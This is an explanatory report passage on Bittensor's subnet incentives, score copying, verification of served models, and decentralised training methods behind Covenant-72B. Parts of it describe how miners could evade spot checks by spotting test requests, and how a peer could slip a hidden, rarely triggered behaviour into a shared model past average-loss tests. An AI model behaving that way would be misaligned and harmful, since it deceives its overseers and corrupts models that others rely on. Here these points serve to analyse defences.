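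All of these results concern only collusion and assume that honest validators know the correct scores. Whether an honest validator can recognise good work depends on the tests that each subnet's owner writes.

### Validators who copy scores

Testing miners costs a validator money, because it has to send them tasks and often needs its own graphics processors to check the answers. A validator can instead copy scores at almost no cost, because they are public on the chain. If it submits a copy of the latest consensus, its scores will usually be close to the next consensus, and it will collect its share of the pay.

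If many validators do this, the network has fewer independent judgements than it appears to. A mistake by the few who still run tests can then spread to most of the stake and become the consensus.

Bittensor counters copying by hiding scores until they are out of date, so a copier can see only old ones. According to Bittensor's *Commit Reveal*, the system encrypts each validator's scores with a time lock before they go on the chain. The key comes from Drand, an independent network that publishes a new random value at regular intervals. Nobody, including the validator who submitted the scores, can open them before Drand publishes the value for a chosen future moment. After a waiting time, one scoring period by default, the chain decrypts the scores and runs Yuma Consensus.

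In earlier versions, validators had to reveal their own scores, so a validator could wait for the others to reveal theirs and withhold its own if they would hurt its standing. Automatic decryption stopped validators from doing this. In October 2025 owners still had to switch the feature on, but it is now on by default.

The remedy works only if scores change during the waiting time. When the ranking of miners is stable, last period's scores closely match this period's, and copying still pays. The developers' main answer is that subnets should demand continuous improvement from their miners. This suits a prediction contest, where yesterday's winner may lose today, better than a chatbot service, whose customers want the same model to work the same way every day. The most dependable miners on such a service have stable scores, which are the easiest to copy.

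### Checking that a miner ran the right model

Chutes (Subnet 64) serves AI models to customers. A miner on a subnet like this is tempted to answer with a smaller model than the customer asked for, or with a compressed copy of the right one. Either option needs less hardware, and the customer may not notice on an easy question.

A validator can test whether a miner used the requested model without judging whether the answer is good. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text. The validator runs its own copy of the requested model on the customer's question and the miner's answer to get the probability of each fragment in the answer. If the miner used the requested model, most of the fragments will be likely. A different model will tend to choose more fragments that are improbable under the requested model. The check is faster than writing the answer because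 the model can process all the fragments of an existing text at once.

The comparison must allow for small differences because different graphics processors round numbers slightly differently. A lightly compressed model may therefore pass. Gensyn's software avoids this problem by producing the same results on different processors.

Validators can check a random sample of answers instead of every one. If they check 5 percent, a miner that always cheats has a 99.4 percent chance of facing at least one check within 100 requests. This deters cheating only if the miner can't tell checks from ordinary requests. Otherwise, it can run the right model for checks and a cheaper one for customers.

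Secure enclaves, the protected hardware in Polosukhin's design, can replace some of this checking. The processor contains a secret key from its manufacturer. When the machine starts, the processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with the key. A validator compares this fingerprint with that of the approved software. If the two match, and the approved software checks the model file before loading it, the validator knows which model is running.

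The same hardware protects customers from the miner. On an ordinary machine, the miner can read every question and answer. Secure hardware encrypts the machine's working memory, so the miner cannot read this text or alter the model while it runs. The miner can still see when requests arrive and roughly how much data they contain, and can still shut the machine down. These protections depend on the manufacturer keeping its keys safe and on the chip withstanding attack by someone with physical access to it.

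Even a perfect check of this kind proves only that the right model produced the answer. That is nearly enough for a service like Chutes, because the customer chose the model. Other subnets reward new work, such as a better forecast or an improvement to a partly trained model, so their validators have to measure the value of the work itself, which is harder. Gauntlet, Templar's scoring system for training, was built to do this.

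### What two years of payments show

Lui and Sun, of the rival project FLock.io, looked for a link between pay and performance in the network's records. They collected 6.7 million daily snapshots of wallets on all 64 subnets, from March 2023 to 12 February 2025. Their data end the day before dynamic TAO began, so the study describes the earlier system.

In the median subnet, the richest 1 percent of wallets held about 90 percent of the stake and earned about 24 percent of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of the wallets could have combined to hold a majority of the stake, which would have put them in Z's position in the second example.

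The top 1 percent of wallets would have held a large share of the stake in any case, because most wallets belonged to miners, who don't need stake to do their work. But among validators alone, the top 1 percent still held a median of 66 percent.

The study then measured correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For validators, the correlation between stake and reward was 0.80 to 0.95, roughly as designed. For miners, it was 0.50 to 0.80, while the correlation between performance and reward was only 0.10 to 0.30. Lui and Sun conclude that the network rewarded stake more than quality.

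The evidence on miners is weaker than it looks because it measures performance by a miner's trust score, which doesn't measure quality. Bittensor calculated trust by dividing a miner's total after clipping by its total before clipping. In the first example, A's trust is 0.375 / 0.415, or 90 percent, and B's is 79 percent, although B earns more. A miner whose work every validator rates equally badly has a trust score of 100 percent. Trust and pay would therefore probably be only loosely related even if validators judged every miner perfectly. Bittensor has since stopped calculating the score.

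Lui and Sun take the other correlation to mean that a miner's stake drives its earnings, but the formula for miners' pay includes only the validators' stake. Causation could easily run the other way, since a miner who earns more and keeps the tokens ends up with more stake. Lui and Sun make a strong case that a few wallets controlled the judging, but they don't show whether those wallets judged well.

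Its proposed reforms have similar problems. One would base part of a miner's pay on its trust score, which would reward agreement among validators a second time. Another would cap stake at the 88th percentile and ignore any excess. Applied to the historical data, this cap raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from between 1 and 2 percent to about 20 percent. But holders in those data had no cap to avoid, and a large holder facing one could divide the same tokens among many wallets.

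### Letting investors choose between subnets

Yuma Consensus can only compare miners who do the same task, so dynamic TAO gave investors the job of comparing subnets that do different tasks, such as running a chatbot and looking for drug molecules. Investors who stake TAO in a subnet buy its alpha token, which raises the token's price. Under the original rule, the subnet's share of new TAO was proportional to that price.

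The chain doesn't pay this TAO to a subnet's miners directly but adds it to the pool where people exchange alpha for TAO, so the miners can sell the alpha they earn at a better price. In Bittensor's figures for Subnet 4, Targon, the chain was adding 0.0377 TAO per block to the pool, while participants were earning one new alpha per block, worth 0.0566 TAO. If they had sold all of it, they would have taken out more TAO than the chain was adding. The price could hold only if some of them kept their alpha or outside investors bought it.

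A reasonable argument for this market is that it gives people a reason to investigate subnets, since someone who notices a good product early can profit by buying the subnet's token. Under the old system, the largest validators allocated money that was not theirs. But buyers are betting on the token's future price, which depends on how many other people will want to buy it as well as on how good the subnet's work is. Customers may be happy with a subnet without ever owning its token.

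In *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, Maymin (2026) examined what moved these prices. Maymin teaches at Fairfield University's business school and co-owns a project on Bittensor. He followed the tokens of 128 subnets from February 2025 to March 2026, sorting them every day by market value. Measured in TAO, the smallest third gained an average of 0.87 percent a day, while the largest third lost 0.14 percent.

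He attributes much of this gap to how prices are calculated. In the pools he studied, trades keep the amount of TAO multiplied by the amount of alpha constant, so a buyer who adds 1 percent to the TAO in a pool raises the price by about 2 percent. That takes 5.4 TAO in a pool of 540 TAO, a typical size for the smallest subnets. In a pool of 54,000 TAO, the same purchase would raise the price by 0.02 percent. When participants buy alpha with newly issued TAO, small subnets' prices therefore jump regardless of what their miners are doing.

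Evidence from the December 2025 halving supports Maymin's explanation that new TAO was driving the gap, but does not settle it. If he is right, halving the supply of new TAO should have halved the gap. Over the whole period, the gap fell from 1.17 to 0.51 percentage points a day, close to the prediction, but the fall was not statistically significant once Maymin allowed for movements in the overall market (p = 0.156). It was significant when he compared the 60 days before the halving with the 60 days after (p = 0.044), but in that window the gap shrank by almost four fifths, much more than the theory predicts. The network had also changed its rule for dividing TAO only weeks before the halving, which could also have affected the gap.

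Maymin's effect is also limited because the chain normally adds a matching amount of alpha when it adds TAO to the pools, so the price doesn't move. The effect appears only when somebody, or the chain itself, uses the TAO to buy alpha.

He also found that tokens that had risen over the previous 30 days later outperformed those that had fallen, by 0.68 percentage points a day. He sees a feedback loop in which subnets that attract money receive more new TAO and so attract more money. This could help a subnet grow quickly whether it is good or merely fashionable.

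Investors also can't easily correct pricing mistakes among the smallest subnets. Maymin's strategy of buying small tokens and betting against large ones made money after trading costs with $10,000 spread across all the subnets, but lost money with $100,000 because the trades themselves moved the prices. Somebody who discovered an excellent small subnet could invest only a little before their own buying made its token expensive. Maymin did not measure the quality of any subnet's work, so his results can't show how much of a token's price reflects it.

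### The emission gate of July 2026

Bittensor's developers themselves became dissatisfied with how the market was dividing TAO. By July 2026 the network had abandoned the flow-based rule it adopted the previous November and gone back to average prices. Bittensor's *The V440 Upgrade* (2026) acknowledged that under the price-based rule, "a subnet nobody uses still collects a slice of every block". Because even an unused place on the network was worth money, places were expensive for teams that wanted to build something.

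The upgrade introduced a gate that sharply reduces payments to subnets with low token prices. In the current version, the chain starts with each subnet's share of the total of average prices, s. It then sets a bar, θ, normally at the 32nd-highest share, and multiplies each subnet's share by:

gate = 1 / (1 + (θ / s)³)

A subnet exactly at the bar keeps half of its share. One at twice the bar keeps 89 percent, and one at half the bar keeps 11 percent. The chain then scales up the results to use all of the available TAO. The subnet at twice the bar now receives 32 times as much as the one at half the bar, up from four times as much before the gate.

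The developers estimated the effect on a snapshot of 126 subnets. In their model, the eight largest recipients' share of new TAO rose from 32.8 to 52.7 percent, while the combined share of the 94 subnets below the bar fell from 38.4 to 12.5 percent. The model used the original gate, which set the bar by a slightly different method, and the figures do not show what happened afterwards.

Another rule reduces a subnet's share when it does not pay its miners. Validators can give their scores to a miner account that belongs to the subnet's owner, and the chain then withholds the payment from the owner, as Bittensor's *Miner Burn* explains. If a subnet withholds half of its miners' pay this way, the rule also halves its price share before the gate applies. A subnet that had been at the bar would lose roughly eight ninths of its TAO. This gives owners a strong reason to pay miners, regardless of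 how good those miners are.

The gate makes token prices matter more, especially near the bar. By the developers' estimate, a subnet ranked 36th would receive about 26 percent more TAO if its price share grew by 10 percent. They call this share "demand", but it comes from people who buy the token, and an owner could produce some of it by buying alpha. Brief buying achieves little because the chain averages prices over time and adjusts especially slowly for new subnets. An owner who buys and holds for months can still raise the subnet's share without improving its work.

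## How strangers train one model over the internet

Besides scoring, a subnet that trains a model needs its miners to keep combining their work. The files involved can take days to send over an ordinary internet connection.

### The bandwidth problem

The simplest way to share a training run is data parallelism. Every machine holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch, the text used for one update to the model's weights. Each machine then calculates a gradient, a list with one number per weight that shows how to change that weight to reduce the model's errors. The machines average their gradients and all apply the same update, so their copies are identical when the next batch starts.

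The gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, and the machines exchange it after every batch. Chips in a data centre do this over very fast dedicated links. Home connections upload at about 60 megabits per second (Mbps), according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). At that speed, the exchanges needed to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, would take about 5,000 years. Its developers used 14.8 trillion fragments of text, which AI researchers call tokens (they have nothing to do with cryptocurrency), in batches of 63 million:

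14.8 trillion / 63 million ≈ 235,000 exchanges

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits / 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or 8.3 days per exchange

235,000 × 8.3 days ≈ 1.95 million days, or about 5,300 years

Epoch AI rounds 8.3 days down to 8, which gives its figure of 5,000 years. The factor of 2 covers sending a gradient and receiving the average, and each number takes 32 bits, a standard size. The calculation leaves out the time for the training itself. If each exchange had to finish within ten minutes on the same connection, the model could have at most about 600 million weights.

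### Exchanging less data, less often

The biggest saving comes from exchanging updates less often. In DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, each machine takes many training steps on its own copy of the model, then subtracts its new weights from its starting weights to get a pseudo-gradient. The machines average their pseudo-gradients and use the average to update the shared model. Training locally between exchanges is an older idea, but DiLoCo made it work well for language models, partly by carrying some of each shared update over into the next.

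Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo ran up to 500 local steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which would cut the 5,000 years to a little over ten. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, and the problem gets worse as more machines join. Going from one machine to eight lowers quality as much as cutting computing power by a factor of 1.5. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 machines would need six times as much computation as a data centre to produce an equally good model.

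The machines can also use fewer bits for each number. Rounding from 32 bits to 8 cuts the traffic to a quarter, and rounding to 4 cuts it to an eighth. With 2 bits, a number can take only four values. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), by Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, mostly at Covenant and universities in Montreal, presents SparseLoCo, the method that Templar uses. The researchers measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. It was 2.70 with both 32 bits and 2 bits, but rose to 4.79 with 1 bit.

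Another option is to send only the largest changes. Templar's miners divide the weights into blocks of 4,096 and send the 64 largest changes from each, or 1.56 percent. They must also send the position of each change so that the recipient knows which weight it belongs to. This reduces the saving, because each position takes 12 bits, six times as many as the change itself. When Sarfi and colleagues sent a random 1.56 percent of the changes instead of the largest, the loss rose from 2.74 to 3.05.

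Error feedback recovers much of what this leaves out. Each machine keeps a record of the changes it didn't send and adds them to its next pseudo-gradient. In SparseLoCo the record shrinks by 5 percent each round, so old changes fade. Suppose a weight changes by 2 units every round, but a change must exceed 5 to be large enough to send. The record stands at 2 after the first round and at 0.95 × 2 + 2 = 3.9 after the second. In the third round it reaches 0.95 × 3.9 + 2 = 5.7, and the machine sends it.

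This technique also predates the token networks. In *LoCo* (2024), a GPT-2 model with 345 million weights did about as well with 4-bit gradients and error feedback as with 16-bit training. Sarfi and colleagues combined it with local steps and sparse updates, and compared the methods on a model with 512 million weights and eight workers:

| Method | Exchanges | Size of each update | Total sent per worker | Final loss |
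|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 2,445 | 1.02 GB | about 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, 15 local steps | 163 | 512 MB | about 84 GB | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, 15 local steps, largest 3.12% | 163 | 17 MB | about 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, 15 local steps, largest 0.78% | 163 | 5 MB | about 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

Sending only 3.12 percent of the changes, SparseLoCo almost matched ordinary training with about 0.11 percent of the traffic. It also beat DiLoCo, which sends all of the changes. Sarfi and colleagues think SparseLoCo's record of unsent changes serves the same purpose as DiLoCo's carry-over from earlier updates.

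The near-tie depends on the settings. With 16 workers each sending 1.56 percent of their changes, the loss was 2.76 with rounds of 15 local steps and 2.92 with rounds of 50, compared with 2.69 for ordinary training. Templar's largest run also used 1.56 percent, with up to 20 participants and rounds of 30 local steps, a length between the two tested. The gap measured on a small model may not carry over to one more than a hundred times larger, but there is little reason to assume it disappears.

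Even with small updates, machines sit idle waiting for one another. Streaming DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues published in 2025, reduces the wait by dividing the model into parts and exchanging one part at a time while training continues. The machines send the same total amount of data, but not all at once. When Sarfi and colleagues added streaming to SparseLoCo, the largest single transfer fell from 35 to 12 megabytes and the final loss didn't change. The drawback is that a machine trains for a while on values that the exchange is about to replace.

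Prime Intellect needed only two of these methods to train INTELLECT-1, 100 local steps and 8-bit numbers. The company approved participants in advance, and they had up to 112 NVIDIA H100 chips at 14 sites. They trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges, which took about 8 minutes each, so their chips were computing about 82 percent of the time. Epoch AI estimates that the model is about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which a Chinese lab trained with a similar amount of computation around the same time. That comparison suggests a modest loss of quality for the amount of computation used.

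Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth won't limit such runs soon, although nobody has tested all of the methods together at scale. Erdil is less optimistic, arguing that distance makes frontier training on scattered computers almost impossible. His point about delays is strongest when chips must exchange updates constantly. If they exchange updates once every 20 minutes and train locally in between, a delay of a fraction of a second hardly matters. But his argument also assumes that the computers are ordinary ones, and training locally between updates doesn't address that limitation.

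### Splitting the model between machines

In all of these methods, every participant needs enough memory to hold the whole model. Training takes far more memory than inference because the machine also stores gradients and running averages for each weight. A common setup needs about 16 bytes per weight, or more than 1.1 terabytes for a model with 72 billion weights. A gaming computer's graphics card has a few dozen gigabytes at most.

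Model parallelism gets around this limit by giving each machine only part of the model. In SWARM, which Ryabinin and colleagues described in 2023, each machine holds a few of the model's layers. It processes a piece of text, sends the intermediate results to a machine with the next layers, and later receives the corrections passed back. This arrangement suits larger models better because machines spend a smaller share of their time communicating. If a model becomes twice as wide, each machine sends about twice as much data but does about four times as much calculation.

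Pluralis shrinks the intermediate results to as little as a hundredth of their size by forcing them into patterns that can be described with far fewer numbers. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis trained a model with 8 billion weights this way, and another with 7.5 billion on a network of volunteers.

On Bittensor's Subnet 9, miners used to compete to train complete models, which in August 2024 had between 700 million and 14 billion weights. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) explain in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* why the subnet abandoned this approach. A miner could train only a model that fitted on its own machine, and because the winner took the whole reward, miners had a reason to hoard good models. IOTA makes miners cooperate by giving each of them some of the layers of a single model. Quinque and colleagues claim that this design can train frontier-scale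 models without large machines, but their paper is a technical introduction and does not describe a run of that size.

Dividing a model among machines means they have to pass data along for every batch, so a slow connection or a missing machine can hold up the rest. It also makes the work harder to judge, because testing the output of a miner with six layers requires the other layers.

After a shutdown, participants who each held only a few of the model's layers would have to reassemble the model before they could resume training.

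### Reinforcement learning with remote workers

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across many machines because much of the work is inference. Remote machines generate attempts at a task and send back only text. Training then makes the better attempts more likely.

The workers do need the latest version of the model, which is a large download. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, workers therefore keep using an older version, often two to five updates behind, while the new one arrives. This requires extra computation, because the training machines have to run the workers' attempts through the current model again before training on them.

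Prime Intellect began its INTELLECT-2 run in April 2025 (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 409*). The run started with QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and used more than 800 nodes to write attempts at problems, according to Epoch AI. If every attempt at a problem earned the same score, the model could learn nothing from comparing them, so the system discarded them and had the nodes write more. This moved even more of the work to the nodes, which used four times as much computing power as the machines that updated the weights.

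INTELLECT-2 was the largest decentralised run of its kind as of December 2025. It shows that scattered machines can improve a model that a company has already published, the route to proliferation that worried Kryś and colleagues. But Prime Intellect returned to centralised training for INTELLECT-3, a larger run of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### A training round on Covenant-72B

Unlike INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2, Templar paid strangers through an open blockchain market to pretrain a model. Its largest run produced Covenant-72B. The run started on 12 September 2025, according to *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report from the lab Covenant AI.

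In the system described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each participant, or peer, held a full copy of the model and downloaded its assigned text in advance. In each round, it trained for 20 minutes, taking 30 local steps. It compressed its pseudo-gradient with SparseLoCo and uploaded the file to its own storage space at Cloudflare, a large American internet company. A validator tested some of the files and chose up to 20 for the update. All the peers downloaded the chosen files, averaged them and applied the result, so they began the next round with the same model.

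The compression reported in the paper, more than 146 times, follows from SparseLoCo's settings. An uncompressed block of 4,096 changes takes 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits. A compressed block has 64 changes, each with 2 bits for its size and 12 for its position, so it takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, a ratio of 146.3. The 30 local steps between uploads multiply the saving, so a peer uploaded about 4,400 times less data than it would have with ordinary data parallelism.

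By the same arithmetic, uploading DeepSeek-V3's updates over a 60 Mbps connection would take about seven months instead of 2,700 years. Downloading is now the harder part, because each peer in this system fetches the others' files separately and so has to download more as the number of peers grows.

### How Gauntlet chooses contributions

An open training run has to cope with peers who are careless, lazy or malicious. Templar uses a system called Gauntlet to deal with them. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of Gauntlet on a model with 1.2 billion weights. Steeves, Bittensor's co-founder, co-wrote the paper.

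The validator has its own copy of the model, and it tries out a peer's contribution to see whether the model gets better. If θ is the current set of weights, Δ the contribution, D a small sample of text and β a small step size, the score is the fall in loss, L:

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

A useful contribution lowers the loss and gets a positive score. Testing every peer this way would take too long, so in the smaller run the validator tested five per round. Scores also varied a lot between rounds, even for a peer that had changed nothing. Gauntlet therefore ranks the tested peers against one another and feeds only the rankings into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. A peer's rating builds up over many rounds.

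Since the files are public, a peer could upload a copy of somebody else's. To catch this, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own text for the round and compares how much the peer's contribution improves the model on that text and on random text. Training on the assigned text should usually produce a larger improvement there, an advantage that a copied file should lack. In the 2025 version, the validator records each comparison as plus or minus one, keeps a running average, and multiplies the peer's rating by it. If a peer keeps copying, its average falls towards zero, which reduces its pay.

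Other checks require less computation and cover many more peers in each round. The validator checks that each file arrived on time and in the right format. Each peer also sends a tiny sample of its weights, which the validator uses to estimate how many updates separate the peer's copy of the model from the validator's. A peer fails if the two copies differ by more than three updates, and each failure cuts its multiplier by a quarter.

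The smaller run paid each peer in proportion to the square of how far its score was above the lowest score, so a peer twice as far above the lowest earned four times as much. This gave someone with ten graphics processors a reason to run them as one strong peer rather than ten weak ones. The update weighted the best 15 contributions equally and left out the rest.

In simulations, Gauntlet rated a peer higher when it trained on twice as much text and lower when it fell three rounds behind. The real model, which has 1.2 billion weights, scored 51.0 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the same as a conventionally trained model. But the peers may have used more text, since Lidin and colleagues estimate that they trained on between 100 and 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for the conventional model.

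They also acknowledge that a harmful contribution can get through if the tests don't detect it, or if it arrives before the peer's rating has dropped. On the larger run, the system scaled each contribution relative to the median size so that no single file could dominate the average, which protects against crude sabotage. But a peer could in principle train honestly and also add a hidden behaviour that ordinary text never triggers, and a test of average loss would probably miss it.

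Gauntlet measures quality much better than the trust scores that Lui and Sun studied, because it tests what each contribution does to the model. But it works because pretraining has a clear measure of success that a validator can calculate in moments. A chatbot service or a drug-discovery subnet has no comparable measure.

### How much time the machines spent computing

Lidin and colleagues report that communication took an average of 70 seconds per round on Covenant-72B. Each round also included 20 minutes of training, so the machines were computing 94.5 percent of the time. Covenant AI's report gives a similar figure, with 6 percent of the time lost to communication. INTELLECT-1's machines were computing 82 percent of the time on a model a seventh of the size.

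These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's connection speeds of at most 110 Mbps for uploads and 500 Mbps for downloads. At 896 bits per block, a compressed update for 72.7 billion weights is about 2 gigabytes, which takes 145 seconds to upload at 110 Mbps. Downloading 19 other updates at 500 Mbps takes about ten minutes. If the peers uploaded first and then downloaded at those speeds, they would have spent only about 62 percent of their time computing.

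So either the connections were faster or the files were smaller than the published settings imply. Sarfi and colleagues describe the 70 seconds as a test measurement for a 70-billion-weight model, which is weaker evidence than a log of the whole run. The rounds could also have been slower. The run's roughly 6,190 rounds would take 91 days at 1,270 seconds each, but BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain company's blog, dates the announcement of the finished model to 10 March 2026, almost six months after the start. Interruptions and the later chat training could account for some or all of the difference.

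Even the slower estimate would be a large improvement over training without compression, which would have required each peer to spend almost six hours uploading a gradient at 110 Mbps after every step.

### The size and quality of the model

Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion weights, and its peers trained it on about 1.1 trillion text tokens. At six operations per weight for each token, the run took:

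6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

That is eight times the size of INTELLECT-1. The total amount of text is an estimate because peers send only pseudo-gradients, so nobody else sees how much they have processed. Covenant AI calculates it from the number of active miners and the amount of text its standard software should process, with a correction for failed uploads.

Lidin and colleagues compared the model with two earlier decentralised ones, INTELLECT-1 and Nous Research's Consilience, and with two that their developers trained in data centres. LLM360 K2 is an open research model with 65 billion weights, and LLaMA-2-70B is a model that Meta released in 2023. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

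| Test | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.8 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

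The gap between Covenant-72B and the earlier decentralised models is largest on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. Random guessing scores about 25 percent. Consilience did no better than that, and INTELLECT-1 not much better. Covenant-72B is much closer to LLaMA-2-70B, ahead on two of the seven tests and behind on five.

Its lead on MMLU came only at the end of training. After 1.09 trillion text tokens, almost all of them from ordinary web pages, it scored 62.5, below both data-centre models. The peers then trained it on another 14 billion tokens of selected material, including instructions, code and mathematics, and the score rose to 67.1. This final stage is legitimate, since other developers finish their models in a similar way, but it means the result reflects the choice of text as well as the training method.

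The same caution applies to efficiency. By the same formula, LLaMA-2-70B took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so Covenant-72B came close to it with a little over half the computation. But Covenant-72B also trained on a better collection of web text, published after LLaMA-2. Lidin and colleagues admit the comparisons are not controlled. A fair test would train the same model on the same text in a data centre, which Sarfi and colleagues say would be too expensive.

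The chat version's results are also mixed. It scored 26.3 on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 19.1 for K2's chat model. On GSM8K, which has simpler word problems, it scored 63.9 against K2's 79.0. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, wrote that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024, but that it "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026". Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with developers in this field, but the scores in the table support his assessment. Still, unvetted peers trained a model about as good as a data-centre model from 2023.

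Lidin and colleagues also call it the largest collaborative pretraining run over the internet up to that point. 0G Labs (2026), another blockchain company, disputed this in a press release two weeks later, saying it had trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025 using technology developed with China Mobile. But the size of a run depends just as much on the amount of text as on the number of weights. Outsiders also could not yet test the claim, because 0G Labs promised to publish weights only from a new version that it was still training. And a company that runs distant machines for itself does not show how to train a model with strangers.

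### Seventy contributors with commodity hardware

BlockEden.xyz wrote that more than 70 independent contributors had trained the model "on commodity hardware". In a Hacker News thread started by the user bilsbie, someone claiming to be an author of the work also mentioned more than 70 contributors and said there was no data centre. But the model's download page on Hugging Face, *Covenant-72B*, lists "20+" participants, and Clark counted about 20.

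The validator accepted at most 20 contributions in any one round, and 16.9 on average. Peers came and went, and at least 70 different peer accounts contributed to the model over the whole run. An average of 24.4 peers were active at a time, so about three in ten submissions went unused. Some of these failed Gauntlet's checks, and others came from peers the system kept in reserve to replace any that dropped out.

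The word "independent" is harder to justify. Lidin and colleagues counted blockchain accounts, and they treat 70 as a minimum because an account can change owners. But one person can also register several accounts. As long as each account does its own training, Gauntlet's checks give no grounds to reject them, and squaring the scores makes the practice less profitable but doesn't prevent it. The number of people or companies could therefore be higher or lower than 70.

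The internet connections were "commodity" if the speeds in the paper are right, but the hardware was not. The lab expected each peer to have at least eight B200s, which are among NVIDIA's most powerful data-centre chips. A server with eight of them costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Twenty such peers have 160 chips, so the run was much more like a small, dispersed data centre than a network of home computers. Peers need such powerful hardware mostly because a full copy of the model takes so much memory, and only splitting the model would let home computers take part.

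An authority trying to stop such a run could find twenty of these large servers, many of them probably rented, much more easily than thousands of gaming computers. But reserve peers were already available to replace any that it removed.

### The parts that depended on Covenant

Anyone could join as a peer, but Covenant remained in charge of the run. It wrote the software and the scoring rules, and it chose and prepared the training text. When fewer peers took part than expected, the team held the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, constant for 13,500 steps so that training could last longer. When progress stalled later, it reduced the size of the shared updates by about a third. Whenever miners found ways to work faster, the team shortened the time they had for each round. Someone had to watch the run and make these decisions, and the peers had to follow them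 to stay synchronized.

In the 2025 design by Lidin and colleagues, only the validator with the most stake publishes the list of selected peers and the saved copies of the model that newcomers start from. They wrote that later versions could decentralise both. Covenant AI reported that during the 72B run, the validator responsible for the saved copies sometimes failed, for example because it ran out of memory, which caused peers to fall out of step. Yuma Consensus can combine several validators' scores to divide the pay, but it can't supply the list of peers if the validator that publishes it fails.

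All of the updates passed through Cloudflare. Each peer had its own storage account there, so closing one would not have stopped the exchange, but Cloudflare could have interrupted it by closing them all. The peers could probably have moved to another provider, since the software uses a standard storage format. The team did the chat training itself, outside the network.

By the standard of Kryś and colleagues, the run was open to participants but centrally managed. The managers could have ended it by withholding the list of selected peers, although everyone involved would have kept a copy of the model. Covenant has also published the weights, including intermediate versions, under a licence that lets anyone build on them.

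Covenant's departure in April 2026 tested whether the subnet could train without its managers. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that the people who stayed renamed the subnet Teutonic and planned to train a model with a trillion weights in about four weeks. That is 14 times as many weights as Covenant-72B. If each peer still had to hold the whole model, it would need roughly 100 B200s instead of eight, and each compressed update would grow from 2 gigabytes to about 27.

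## How far the networks are from the frontier, and whether they could catch up

A network can offer customers a model that its own participants trained, or one that a company trained and published. The models that strangers have trained together are years behind the best, but the published models that networks can serve are only months behind.

### The gap in computing power

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest AI models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4, had used about 1,000 times more training compute than the largest decentralised pretraining runs it found. Those runs were INTELLECT-1, Pluralis's 8-billion-weight model and Nous Research's 40-billion-weight Consilience, which had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

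Epoch AI also compared the hardware running at the time. Templar was the largest active network it could find, with an effective speed of 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. A frontier data centre, such as Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, could manage about 3 × 10²⁰, roughly 300 times as many, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and chips running at 30 percent of their theoretical speed.

The estimate for Templar looks too high. At 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, the network would have finished training Covenant-72B, which took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, in six days. The run lasted at least three months, so its average speed was at most about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, roughly one five-thousandth of the data centre's. Epoch AI may have counted everyone connected to the network, including peers whose work Templar didn't use, but those peers were only about three in ten of the total, too few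 to explain a fifteenfold difference. The factor of 1,000 is more reliable because it compares whole training runs.

### Why the trends meet in about 2031

Decentralised runs were growing much faster than frontier ones. Their scale had increased 600,000 times since 2020, which Epoch AI converts to about 20 times a year. Frontier runs were growing about 5 times a year. Each year would therefore shrink the gap by a factor of 20 / 5 = 4, and a gap of 1,000 would close after t years, where:

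4ᵗ = 1,000

t = log 1,000 / log 4 ≈ 5.0 years

Epoch AI estimates that catching up would take five and a half years, which fits a starting gap of about 2,000-fold. The growth rate matters far more than the size of the gap, since doubling the gap adds only six months. If decentralised runs grew 10-fold a year instead of 20-fold, catching up would take ten years, and at 5-fold a year they would never catch up.

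Rapid growth is also easiest from a small base. Moving from an experiment on a few machines to Covenant-72B took roughly 160 data-centre chips running at once. Another hundredfold increase over the same period would take about 16,000. If training runs grew 20-fold every year for five and a half years, the last would be about 14 million times larger than the first.

### Folding@home, Bitcoin and idle chips

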